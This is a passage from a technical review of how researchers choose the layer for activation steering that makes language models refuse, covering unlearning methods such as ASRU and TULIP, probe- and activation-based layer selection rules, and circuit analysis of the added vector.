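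ASRU departs further from LUNAR in its choice of reference set. LUNAR steers towards prompts that the model declines, whereas ASRU steers towards prompts about which the model knows nothing. These have the same effect only if the model declines when it doesn't know the answer, and Guang and colleagues note that pretrained multimodal models typically don't refuse unprompted. A model that has just learned to answer questions about hundreds of strangers may well make up an answer about one more. In that case, a vector towards unseen faces steers the model partly towards confident guessing, which could be why refusals stayed rare at every layer they report.

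### Reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing

After the steering stage, ASRU trains the model further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ replies, called rollouts, and a rule gives each one a reward $R_i$. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

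Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Comparing rollouts with each other avoids the need to train a separate model to estimate how good a reply is.

Let $\rho_i$ be the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

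The clipping removes the benefit of changing a rollout's probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ in one update. The last term penalises the current model $\pi_\theta$ for diverging from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and Guang and colleagues give it a weight $\beta$ of 0.1.

Each training example in ASRU pairs a forget question with a boundary question, a similar one that the model should still answer. Each reply gets the reward for the first condition below that fits, and the total reward is the sum of the two. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the true answer.

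| Reply | Reward on a forget question | Reward on a boundary question |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | 1 |
| Contains a refusal phrase | 1 | 0 |
| Overlaps in wording | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is between 0 and 0.4 | 0.5 if ROUGE-L is above 0.6 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ASRU takes its refusal phrases from *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which also treats unlearning as learning when to refuse. ASRU therefore chooses the layer and trains the model using phrase matching, which Shen and colleagues rejected.

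### Three layers and a lead of 0.002

To choose the layer, Guang and colleagues intervene at each candidate layer, sample rollouts as GRPO would, and count refusals. For Qwen3-VL-4B, they report three layers:

| Layer | Share of rollouts with a refusal |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.046 |
| 17 | 0.080 |
| 18 | 0.078 |

They chose layer 17, and it is the only intervention layer they give for any of the three models.

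They do not give the number of rollouts, and without it nobody can tell how much of these differences is noise. What we can calculate is how many rollouts it would take to tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each layer needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This comes to about 800 rollouts per layer for 0.080 and 0.046, and about 285,000 for 0.080 and 0.078. The actual numbers needed would be higher because rollouts from the same prompt resemble one another.

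If each layer had 500 rollouts, for example, the three rates would correspond to 23, 40 and 39 refusals. Layer 17 would lead layer 18 by only one refusal, and repeating the experiment would reverse their order nearly half the time. The gap between layers 16 and 17 would be more believable, though not certain.

Layers 17 and 18 perform so similarly that either would serve equally well in practice. The missing layers are a bigger concern. The rate jumps between layers 16 and 17 and then levels off, but the table stops at layer 18, so the peak could lie at layer 19 or later. Layer 17 is slightly before the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B's 36 layers, whereas researchers mostly found refusal layers past the middle in other Qwen models, including layer 20 of 36 in the text-only Qwen3 8B. A table covering layers 12 to 26 would have been far more informative than a more precise comparison of layers 17 and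 18.

### The strength table

Guang and colleagues chose the strength for the same model from four values. The retain score appears to be ROUGE-L on retained questions:

| Steering strength | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with a refusal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Retain score | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The refusal rate starts to rise only at the highest strength, 3, where the retain score is still unchanged. These results give no reason to stop there. A strength of 5 or 10 might have produced many more refusals with little damage, or it might have ruined the text.

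The refusal rate for layer 17 also differs between the two tables. It is 0.05 here, at the chosen strength of 3, but 0.080 in the layer comparison, and Guang and colleagues do not explain why. They may have compared the layers at a different strength, on other prompts or at another stage of training. If the settings were the same, repeating the measurement changed the result by about 0.03, which is 15 times the difference between layers 17 and 18 and enough to put layer 17 level with layer 16.

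The strengths for the other models were 0.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.8 for LLaVA. In the 4B model, a strength of 0.2 produced refusals in only 1% of rollouts. Raw strengths don't transfer between models, so 0.2 may have a stronger effect in the 8B model. But the layer comparison for the 4B model doesn't establish that layer 17 was a good choice for the 8B model.

### What a refusal rate of 8% is good for

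A steered model that refuses 8% of the time would be useless as a finished product. As a starting point for GRPO, it may be good enough. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does, so a group of rollouts teaches refusal directly only if it contains at least one. If each rollout is a refusal with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - p)^G$$

With eight rollouts per group, a number chosen only for illustration, the chances are:

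| Refusal rate | Chance of at least one refusal in eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| 0.080 | 49% |
| 0.078 | 48% |
| 0.046 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 8% |

In a group with one refusal and seven replies that each earn 0.1 on the forget question, the average reward is 0.21, so the refusal has an advantage of about 0.79 and each of the others about −0.11. The update makes refusing more likely, the next groups contain more refusals, and the process speeds up. If all eight replies earn 0.1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the forget question. At a refusal rate of 0.01, only about one group in 13 provides this first push towards refusal, compared with about half at 0.080.

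By this reasoning, choosing layer 17 over layer 18 makes no noticeable difference, while choosing it over layer 16 could speed up early training. But a longer training run or larger groups would compensate for a lower starting rate. With 14 rollouts per group instead of eight, a rate of 0.046 would also give a 48% chance.

However, the partial rewards provide a signal even in a group without refusals. Suppose four replies reproduce the true answer and earn 0, while the other four earn 0.5 for a small overlap in wording. Training then favours the second four, which moves the model away from the private answer but not necessarily towards refusing.

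In one of the paper's examples, the true answer is "The person currently resides in Vancouver." The made-up reply "She lives in Berlin" shares only the word "in" with it, so its ROUGE-L is about 0.2 and it gets a reward of 0.5. "Vancouver is her home" has the same overlap. If the rule for a match compares whole answers, that reply also gets 0.5, even though it reveals where she lives. The reward for a refusal is twice as high, so training should favour refusals once the model starts producing them. Until then, the rule can push the model towards rewording the true answer.

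Adding the rewards for the paired questions makes the signal even less informative. A rollout gets 1.1 in total whether it refuses the forget question and earns only 0.1 on the boundary question, or answers the boundary question correctly and earns 0.1 on the forget question.

### Ablations

Guang and colleagues tested how much each part of ASRU contributes by removing one part at a time, using Qwen3-VL-8B with 5% of the profiles to forget. GPT-4o-mini gave replies to forget questions two scores from 0 to 5, one for refusing in a way that fits the question and one for not leaking the answer. Generation quality is the average of these two scores.

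| Version | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Generation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 55.00% | 51.59% | – |
| Full ASRU | 30.83% | 53.74% | 3.01 |
| Without steering | 48.33% | 55.48% | 0.27 |
| Without GRPO | 54.17% | 51.92% | 0.38 |
| Without boundary questions | 26.40% | 28.95% | 4.18 |

Steering alone lowered the model's accuracy on the forget set by less than one point, and its replies scored only 0.38. GRPO alone lowered accuracy somewhat more but almost never led to good refusals. Combining the two raised the score to 3.01, about eight times the score with steering alone.

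This fits the idea that steering produces a few refusals, which GRPO then reinforces. It also fits the worry about partial rewards, since GRPO without steering moved the model away from the true answers without teaching it to decline. The evidence is indirect because Guang and colleagues do not report how often the 8B model refused in its first rollouts, with or without steering, and other effects of the edited matrix might have helped.

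The version without boundary questions is the worst model, even though it has the highest generation quality in the table. Its accuracy on retained questions fell by almost half, which suggests over-refusal. The quality score doesn't reflect this because it covers only questions that the model should refuse.

The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. Full ASRU averaged 3.34 across the two scores with GPT-5.1 as judge, 1.64 with Claude 4.5, and 3.35 with three human annotators. Under all three AI judges, ASRU still scored well above the other unlearning methods, none of which reached an average of 1.

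The most useful ablation for choosing a layer would have been to run the complete procedure at several layers and compare the finished models. A high refusal rate in the first rollouts matters only if it leads to a better model after GRPO, and the paper doesn't test whether it does. The comparison would need several training runs per layer, because a single run could easily mislead. With the same model and layer, generation quality was 3.01 when 5% of the material was to be forgotten, 4.48 at 10% and 2.77 at 15%.

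### Steering at test time, and a layer for every answer

*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses activation steering for unlearning in multimodal models. It applies the steering at test time and trains no weights, so an operator can change the layer or the strength later. This suits a company that serves the model from its own computers, but it offers no protection once the weights are public. LUNAR and ASRU handle that case better.

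Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, question whether one layer can suit a whole forget set. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all of TOFU's fictional authors and another on all but the authors to be forgotten. In answers about those authors, the second copy predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, mostly because much of any answer is predictable. When the researchers took the first copy's activation at the last token and put it in the same place in the second copy, accuracy rose to 100%. So from some layer onwards, that activation is enough to determine the answer, even in a model that never learned it.

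The layer at which this begins varies widely from one answer token to the next, so TULIP picks a layer for each token of each answer. It converts every layer's activation into word scores, using the model's own final conversion step, and finds the earliest layer from which the right token ranks first and stays first. Training then removes the part of the activation that points towards that token.

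Kim and colleagues also tested their loss at one fixed layer for all answers, varying the layer. The results were best near the second-to-last layer, though choosing a layer for each token worked better. This is compatible with the middle layers chosen for LUNAR and ASRU. In TULIP, a loss measured at layer 30 trains all the layers up to 30, so using a later layer also lets more weights change. In LUNAR and ASRU, only one matrix changes, whichever layer is chosen.

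LUNAR did poorly when Kim and colleagues ran it on PISTOL. In Llama 2 7B, its forget quality was 0.08, compared with 0.80 for TULIP. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the data to be forgotten, so a high value means that the test detected little difference between them.

The two methods' different goals explain much of this gap. When asked for the name of an author in the data to be forgotten, the model that had never seen that data made up a name, and so did the model after TULIP. After LUNAR, the model replied that the name was not provided. Kim and colleagues consider that refusal a departure from proper unlearning, but Shen and colleagues had argued in the LUNAR paper that invented answers are unacceptable because an ordinary chat model replies that it doesn't know when it lacks the answer.

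Both descriptions of an ignorant model are accurate because they describe different models. A chat model as released by its developer often says it has no information about an unknown company or author. After fine-tuning on hundreds of questions that all have answers, it tends to answer every question, guessing when it doesn't know. The retrained models in the LUNAR paper also guessed.

For someone who wants refusals, an invented name is a failure, so TULIP's high scores are no reason to switch. Its measurements are still relevant to LUNAR and ASRU. If some answers are complete before layer 17 and others only form later, a vector added at layer 17 may cause refusals more easily in one case than in the other. Kim and colleagues tried their per-token layers with four other unlearning methods, and forgetting increased with all four. They left out LUNAR because it trains the matrix of a single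 layer in isolation. Nobody has yet tested whether choosing a layer for each question would also produce more refusals.

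## Choosing a layer from activations alone

A layer sweep needs many steered runs, but computing the steering vectors already involves recording activations for refused and answered prompts at every layer. Several methods rank the layers using these activations, or others that take little extra computation, without counting the refusals that steering at each layer produces.

### A classifier at every layer

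One approach is to find the layer at which refusal is easiest to read. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, studied models that refuse harmless requests from users who sound distressed. To choose a layer, they took 256 emotionally neutral requests, recorded whether the model helped or refused, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A probe gives each prompt a score

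$$s = \beta \cdot z + b$$

where $z$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, with each number rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training adjusts $\beta$ and $b$ so that refused prompts get high scores and answered prompts get low ones.

They compared the probes by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one:

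$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|A|}\sum_{p \in R}\sum_{q \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[s(p) > s(q)\big]$$

Here $R$ and $A$ are the sets of refused and answered prompts, and a tie counts as half. A useless probe has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. Suppose two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three answered prompts score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

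The best probes reached 0.998 at layer 22 of 32 in Llama and 0.990 at layer 25 of 36 in Qwen. Both layers are later than the ones researchers chose for the same models through steering experiments. Raj chose layer 13 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Cheng and colleagues chose layer 20 for Qwen3 8B.

An AUC near 1 can also result from overfitting. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe trained on only 256 prompts can separate almost any two groups of them. The AUC is informative only on prompts that the probe has not seen.

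### Correlation with refusal confidence

A probe treats refusal as all or nothing, but a model may refuse the same prompt on some attempts and answer it on others. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, used a graded measure instead. They generated five answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer $z_k = 1$ for a refusal or $-1$ otherwise. The refusal confidence is the weighted average

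$$c(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k z_k$$

where the weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and are larger for answers that the model finds more probable. At each layer, they then projected the activation at the last prompt token onto a unit-length steering vector, $p_l(x) = v_l \cdot h_l(x)$, and computed the correlation between $p_l(x)$ and $c(x)$ over all the prompts.

In Qwen3-Next-80B, the correlation peaked at 0.835 at layer 42 of 48, so a linear fit to the projections accounts for about 70% of the variation in refusal confidence. Some of the correlation may reflect the topic of the prompts, because the refusals mostly concerned politically sensitive questions, while many of the answered prompts were about mathematics, code or everyday conversation.

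This peak is later still, at 0.88 of the model's depth, where few layers remain to respond to an added vector.

### Reading refusal and causing it

A layer where a probe can easily detect refusal is not necessarily a good place to add a steering vector. The probe needs only some consistent difference between the activations of refused and answered prompts, whereas steering works only if that difference causes later layers to produce a refusal. Hase and colleagues similarly found that locating a fact in a model did not help with editing it.

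In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 similar questions about real things. The model invented an answer to about 70% of a set of fake questions. Yet from layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe separated the fake questions from the real ones perfectly (AUC 1.000). Choosing the layer with the highest AUC would therefore leave about 20 layers tied.

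The difference in means between fake and real questions also separated them perfectly. Adding this vector to the residual stream, however, made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. The researchers suspect that the vector captured differences in prompt structure.

Galeone and colleagues got better results with a second detection vector, built from the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores. They averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average of the rows for confident ones such as "The". Adding this vector at layers 20 to 25 cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40% without making the model refuse any real questions.

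They then built a refusal vector in the same way, from words such as "cannot", and measured the angle between it and each detection vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.12 for the word-based detection vector and −0.06 for the difference in means. Two unrelated vectors of this length (2,304 numbers) typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in either direction, so the first value is above chance but still means an angle of about 83 degrees.

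At layer 25, fake and real questions lay 49.8 units apart along the word-based detection vector, 6.9 times the average gap along 2,000 random directions used as controls, so the model represented the distinction strongly. In a companion experiment on formatting rather than refusal, a single vector could both detect and change whether the model wrapped its output in code markers. None of 100 random vectors of the same length changed the format, and neither did ten vectors built from irrelevant pairs of words, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its length.

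Turning the detection vector 15 degrees towards the refusal vector gave a useful steering vector. On 60 new fake questions, it raised refusals from 40% to 73% when the names were obviously invented and from 13% to 60% when the questions sounded plausible. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

The experiment does not show that the rotation was necessary. In an earlier trial with 20 fake questions, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%, compared with 60% without steering. The unrotated detection vector reached 85%, so it could also steer the model. The strongest evidence for the objection is the difference-in-means vector, which was a perfect detector but moved the model the wrong way.

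Galeone and colleagues steered their refusal experiments at layers 20 to 25 and did not compare these with earlier layers. Their results are therefore about which vector to add, and only indirectly about where. The same is true of a test by Miao and colleagues, who added several vectors at the layer their probes had selected and counted refusals of harmless requests:

| Vector added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
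|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| Random direction | 19.8% | 5.2% |
| Probe direction | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| Random subspace | 22.4% | 5.2% |
| Refusal subspace | 32.8% | 12.5% |

The probe direction barely did better than a random one, even though the probe was almost perfect. For the last row, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into many recurring features. They kept only the part of the probe direction that the 32 features closest to it could express. This vector roughly doubled refusals in both models. Steering at the chosen layer could therefore cause refusals, even though the direction that was best for detecting them worked poorly.

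These interventions were also weak, applied at a single token with a length of one standard deviation of the prompts' projections. A stronger intervention along the probe direction might have worked.

### Comparing steered activations with natural refusals

A better test of a layer is to add the vector and see what happens further up the model. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, do this without asking the model to write a reply. They tested it on refusal, in eight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The part of the method that concerns inducing refusal works as follows:

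1. Compute a candidate vector, the difference in means, at every layer and at each of the last five tokens of the prompt template.
2. Find the 10% of layers at which the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. These are the evaluation layers.
3. Add one candidate vector at its own layer while the model processes harmless prompts. Record the activations at the evaluation layers, average them over the prompts and join the averages into one long vector, $\bar{a}_+$.
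4. Do the same for harmful prompts without steering, which gives $\bar{b}$.
5. Score the candidate by $\cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b})$.

A high score means that steering has made the model's activations on harmless prompts resemble those on prompts it would naturally refuse. The full score adds a corresponding term for the opposite intervention. The method excludes the last fifth of the layers and any vector with large side effects on harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues do in their selection.

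The score should be computed at layers after the intervention, because adding the full difference in means makes the similarity at the intervention layer close to 1 almost by construction. At later layers, the score measures whether the shift persists through the computation in between.

Siu and colleagues also ran the selection method of Arditi and colleagues, which uses the refusal score, on the same models:

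| Model | Layer chosen with the refusal score | Layer chosen by COSMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 49 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 0 |

Wherever both selection methods found a layer, their choices were at most one layer apart. This is the closest agreement between an activation measure and an output measure for refusal, though neither method selects a layer solely by how many refusals it induces. The choices differed more when the researchers steered with the affine method of Marshall and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two selection methods chose layers 41 and 32.

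On Gemma 2 27B, COSMIC failed by choosing layer 0, the input to the first layer, where a steering vector measured at a template token should be zero. Harmful and harmless activations were unusually similar in this model, so a zero vector could score highly without changing anything, and it would have no side effects for a filter to detect. With the affine method, COSMIC chose layer 21 instead.

COSMIC's main advantage over the refusal score is that nobody has to list the words that open a refusal. It saves little computation, since both methods need a steered pass for every candidate and every prompt. To show that COSMIC works without such a list, Siu and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every validation prompt, which makes counting refusals useless for selection. They removed the instruction for the final test on 512 harmless prompts. With the vectors COSMIC selected, Llama 3.1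 8B and Gemma 2 9B refused them all, Qwen2.5 7B refused 76%, Qwen2.5 72B 63% and Llama 3.1 70B 46%. Gemma 2 27B, with its vector from layer 0, refused 3%. The affine method at layer 21 raised that to 76%.

In a harder version of the experiment, the instruction to refuse everything also applied to the prompts used to compute the steering vectors. COSMIC chose the same layer and token position in Qwen2.5 72B as before, but the refusal rate dropped from 63% to 1% because the vector came from the wrong contrast.

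*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also includes refusal among its tasks. Its method chooses steering directions by curvature, which is computed from second derivatives with respect to the activations and takes about 40 seconds per layer. The final choice of layer still requires steering the model on a small validation set. For refusal, the best layer was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model.

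### How far apart the two groups lie

A cheaper measure, the discriminability index $d'$, needs no steered runs at all. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, compute it from the same activations that give the steering vector. Let $\mu$ be the point halfway between the two group averages at some layer, and $v$ the difference between them. Each activation $a$ gets a position along the line through the averages:

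$$\kappa(a) = \frac{2\,(a - \mu) \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

On this scale, one group always has an average of 1 and the other an average of −1. The index divides the distance between them, which is always 2, by the typical spread within the groups:

$$d' = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_R^2 + s_A^2\right)}}$$

where $s_R^2$ and $s_A^2$ are the variances of $\kappa$ in the refused and answered groups.

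Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, and that we have two matched pairs of prompts:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, refused | (5, 2) | (7, 2) |
| Pair 1, answered | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| Pair 2, refused | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pair 2, answered | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

At both layers, the refused average is (4, 1) and the answered average is (0, 1). The steering vector is therefore (4, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and $\kappa$ simplifies to half of the first number, minus 1.

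At layer A, the refused prompts have positions 1.5 and 0.5, and the answered ones −1.5 and −0.5. The variance in each group is 0.25, so $d' = 2/0.5 = 4$. At layer B, the refused prompts have positions 2.5 and −0.5, and the answered ones −2.5 and 0.5. The variance in each group is 2.25, so $d' = 2/1.5 \approx 1.33$. The groups overlap at layer B, and layer A has the higher index.

Hundia and colleagues tested the index on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They took five of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had used, including sycophancy and hallucination, but not refusal. A full sweep of 22 layers with five strengths took 110 steered runs for each behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ (the top-1 rule) took 5 runs, and trying the three highest layers (the top-3 rule) took 15. The table shows how much of the best layer's improvement each rule recovered,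 as a median over models and behaviours:

| Test and source of the vector | Top-1 | Top-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The third row is closest to the usual way of making refusal vectors. The top-3 rule has a good median there, but it falls far short in some cases. For hallucination in Llama, the top-1 layer raised the score from 0.28 to 0.44 and the top-3 rule raised it to 0.60, while the best layer reached 0.97. The shortfall from the best layer was also largest for hallucination in the multiple-choice tests. This is a reason for caution with knowledge refusals, since Galeone and colleagues found their gap between reading and steering in the same area.

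The sweep covered only layers 10 to 31, so it didn't test whether the index can rule out the earliest layers. The comparison also didn't include a randomly chosen layer as a baseline. If several middle layers work about equally well, picking one of them at random might give much of the same improvement.

### The spread of individual shifts

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, argue that separation is the wrong thing to measure. A steering vector is an average of shifts, one for each matched pair of prompts, so they measure how widely those shifts vary. TopoSteer rescales every number in the activations to a standard deviation of 1 and computes the shift for each pair. It then treats the shifts as points and finds the shortest set of straight lines that connects them all, called a minimum spanning tree. The layer's score is the total length of those lines, and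 TopoSteer chooses the layer with the highest score.

With two pairs, the tree is a single line. In the example above, the shifts at layer A are (6, 0) and (2, 0), which are 4 apart, or 1.79 after rescaling. At layer B they are (10, 0) and (−2, 0), which are 12 apart, or 3.33 after rescaling. TopoSteer therefore picks layer B, even though the second pair shifts against the steering vector there. Choosing by $d'$ gives layer A instead.

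The researchers prove that such reversals are systematic. If the group averages stay fixed and the variation between examples grows, with the rescaling also held fixed, the TopoSteer score rises while a standard measure of separation falls. That measure, which they call discriminability, is the share of the variation along the steering vector that lies between the groups. For two groups of equal size it equals

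$$D = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

so it ranks layers exactly as $d'$ does when both use the same activations. The proof establishes that the two scores can disagree, but only steering can show which of them picks the better layer.

The experiments tested six personality traits, but not refusal, using yes-or-no questions. The table gives the average probability (%) of the intended answer after steering at one layer. LayerNavigator is an earlier rule that sums discriminability and a measure of how consistently the individual shifts point along the steering vector.

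| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Discriminability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

TopoSteer beat a random layer in all five models, but by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. Discriminability did worse than a random layer in three of them, which is hard to reconcile with the good results for $d'$. One likely reason is that the steering strength was always 1 here, whereas Hundia and colleagues tried five strengths at each layer they selected.

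The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons with one, two or three steered layers, but this total takes the better of two versions of the score in each comparison. The standard version alone won seven, lost seven and tied one. The other version, which uses only the directions of the shifts, did much better on Qwen 3B, but a user would need a validation test to know which version to trust.

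### A different layer for each prompt

All these rules give every prompt the same layer. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) found that the most effective layer varies substantially between inputs, and trained a model to predict it from the input. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) extended the idea to several layers at once. They tested Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B on yes-or-no questions about six personality traits, and they also did not test refusal.

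Their method needs steered runs only during training. For each of 200 training prompts, they steered at each of the 32 layers separately and recorded how much the probability of the intended answer increased, which took 6,400 runs. A small neural network then learned to predict these increases from a numerical summary of the prompt. For a new prompt, the network ranks the layers without any steering, and the researchers add vectors at the top few.

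With three layers per prompt, the method achieved 93% of the gain from an exhaustive search in Llama and 66% in Aya. These figures exclude prompts where the model was already almost certain of the intended answer. A single set of three layers, chosen on the training prompts and used for every prompt, raised the probability by 22.6 points in Llama, compared with 26.3 for the per-prompt method. In Aya, the figures were 13.4 and 13.8.

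Most of that advantage came from matching the layers to the intended answer, "yes" or "no", rather than to each prompt. A classifier could usually predict which answer was intended. Nelwan and Wicaksono chose one fixed set of layers for each answer and used the classifier to pick between the two. This did at least as well as the per-prompt method in 20 of 24 comparisons, although finding the two sets took 155 times as many steered runs. With equal numbers of runs, the fixed sets did better in all 12 comparisons in Aya but worse in 8 of 12 in Llama.

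When steering towards refusal, the useful prediction would be whether to steer a given prompt at all. There would be no answer to predict, because the desired outcome is refusal for every steered prompt.

Testing layers by steering can also be quicker than one might expect from the search for shortcuts. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues ran both methods on five models and the same six traits. The per-prompt method averaged 81.3% in 15.9 minutes, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% in 8.4 minutes. Those tests were quick because the model only had to answer yes or no. The refusal score is a similar shortcut for refusal.

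## What the added vector changes inside the model

Researchers can identify a good layer by counting refusals, but to explain why it is good, they have to follow the added vector through the later layers and find the parts of the model that turn it into a refusal.

Cheng and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, steering each model at its best layer. Since the attention heads and MLPs all share the residual stream, we can picture a connection, or edge, from each one to every later one. Gemma has 8,790 edges from the steering layer onwards, and Qwen3 has 195,865.

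They ran each model on the same text with and without the steering vector. At each position where the two runs predicted different next tokens, they took the score of the steered prediction minus the score of the unsteered one. If the steered model would begin with "I" and the unsteered one with "Here", this difference, $m$, is the score of "I" minus the score of "Here". They estimated from gradients how much each edge contributes to $m$, kept the most important edges, and reset the rest to their unsteered values. The share of the steering effect that survives is

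$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $C$ is the set of kept edges, $M$ is all of them and $\emptyset$ is none. If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with it and 4.5 with only the kept edges, the faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

About 10% of the edges were enough to reach 0.85 in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen3. In Gemma and Llama, random sets of edges twice that size recovered less than 0.1. These figures average over steering towards and away from refusal. The effect therefore passes through a fairly small part of the model.

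### Attention and MLPs

An attention head computes two things for each token: scores, which set how much it takes from each token it can see, and values, which determine what it takes. To find out which of them carries the steering effect, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without the vector, stored the scores, and then steered the model with the stored scores in place. They did the same with the values. In two further tests, they subtracted the vector only from the input to the values or only from the input to the MLPs, which leaves in place any changes that earlier components have already made. The table shows how many harmless prompts the steered models still refused:

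| Part shielded from the vector | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention scores | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Attention values, all effects | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Attention values, direct effect only | 65% | 11% | 81% |
| MLPs, direct effect only | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the scores made little difference, while freezing the values roughly halved refusals in two models and almost eliminated them in Llama. Only the last two rows compare attention and the MLPs fairly, because the third row includes indirect effects and the last row doesn't. By that comparison, attention matters more in Llama, the MLPs matter more in Qwen3, and the two are about equal in Gemma.

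A short calculation helps explain why the scores matter so little. Let $A_{ij}$ be the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and let $W$ be the matrix that turns a token's activation into what the head copies. If we add $\alpha v$ to every token and ignore normalisation, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W (h_j + \alpha v) = \sum_j A_{ij} W h_j + \alpha W v$$

because the scores for each token sum to 1. The extra term $\alpha W v$ is the same whichever tokens the head attends to. If a researcher adds the vector only after the prompt, the extra term does depend on the scores, so the result may not carry over to that kind of steering.

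Cheng and colleagues converted $Wv$ into word scores for the most important heads. One head in layer 16 of Gemma consistently gave high scores to words such as "forbidding" and "prohibition". When they converted Llama's steering vector directly, they found no recognisable words related to refusal, but they did find some after the vector had passed through some of the heads. Those heads seem to turn the vector into something closer to the language of refusal.

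This suggests one reason steering at late layers works badly. For one of Gemma's vectors, the important heads include some in layers 15, 16 and 17, right after the vector enters at layer 15. A vector added at layer 18 would miss them. But Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer, so they could not check whether missing these heads reduces refusals. Other important heads are in layers 22 and 23 and might compensate.

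The layer may matter more than how the vector is made. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained two more vectors for the same layer, one to make refusals more probable and one to make the model prefer refusals to answers. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but the important edges overlapped by roughly 90% or more. Different vectors at the same layer can therefore cause refusal through almost the same connections.

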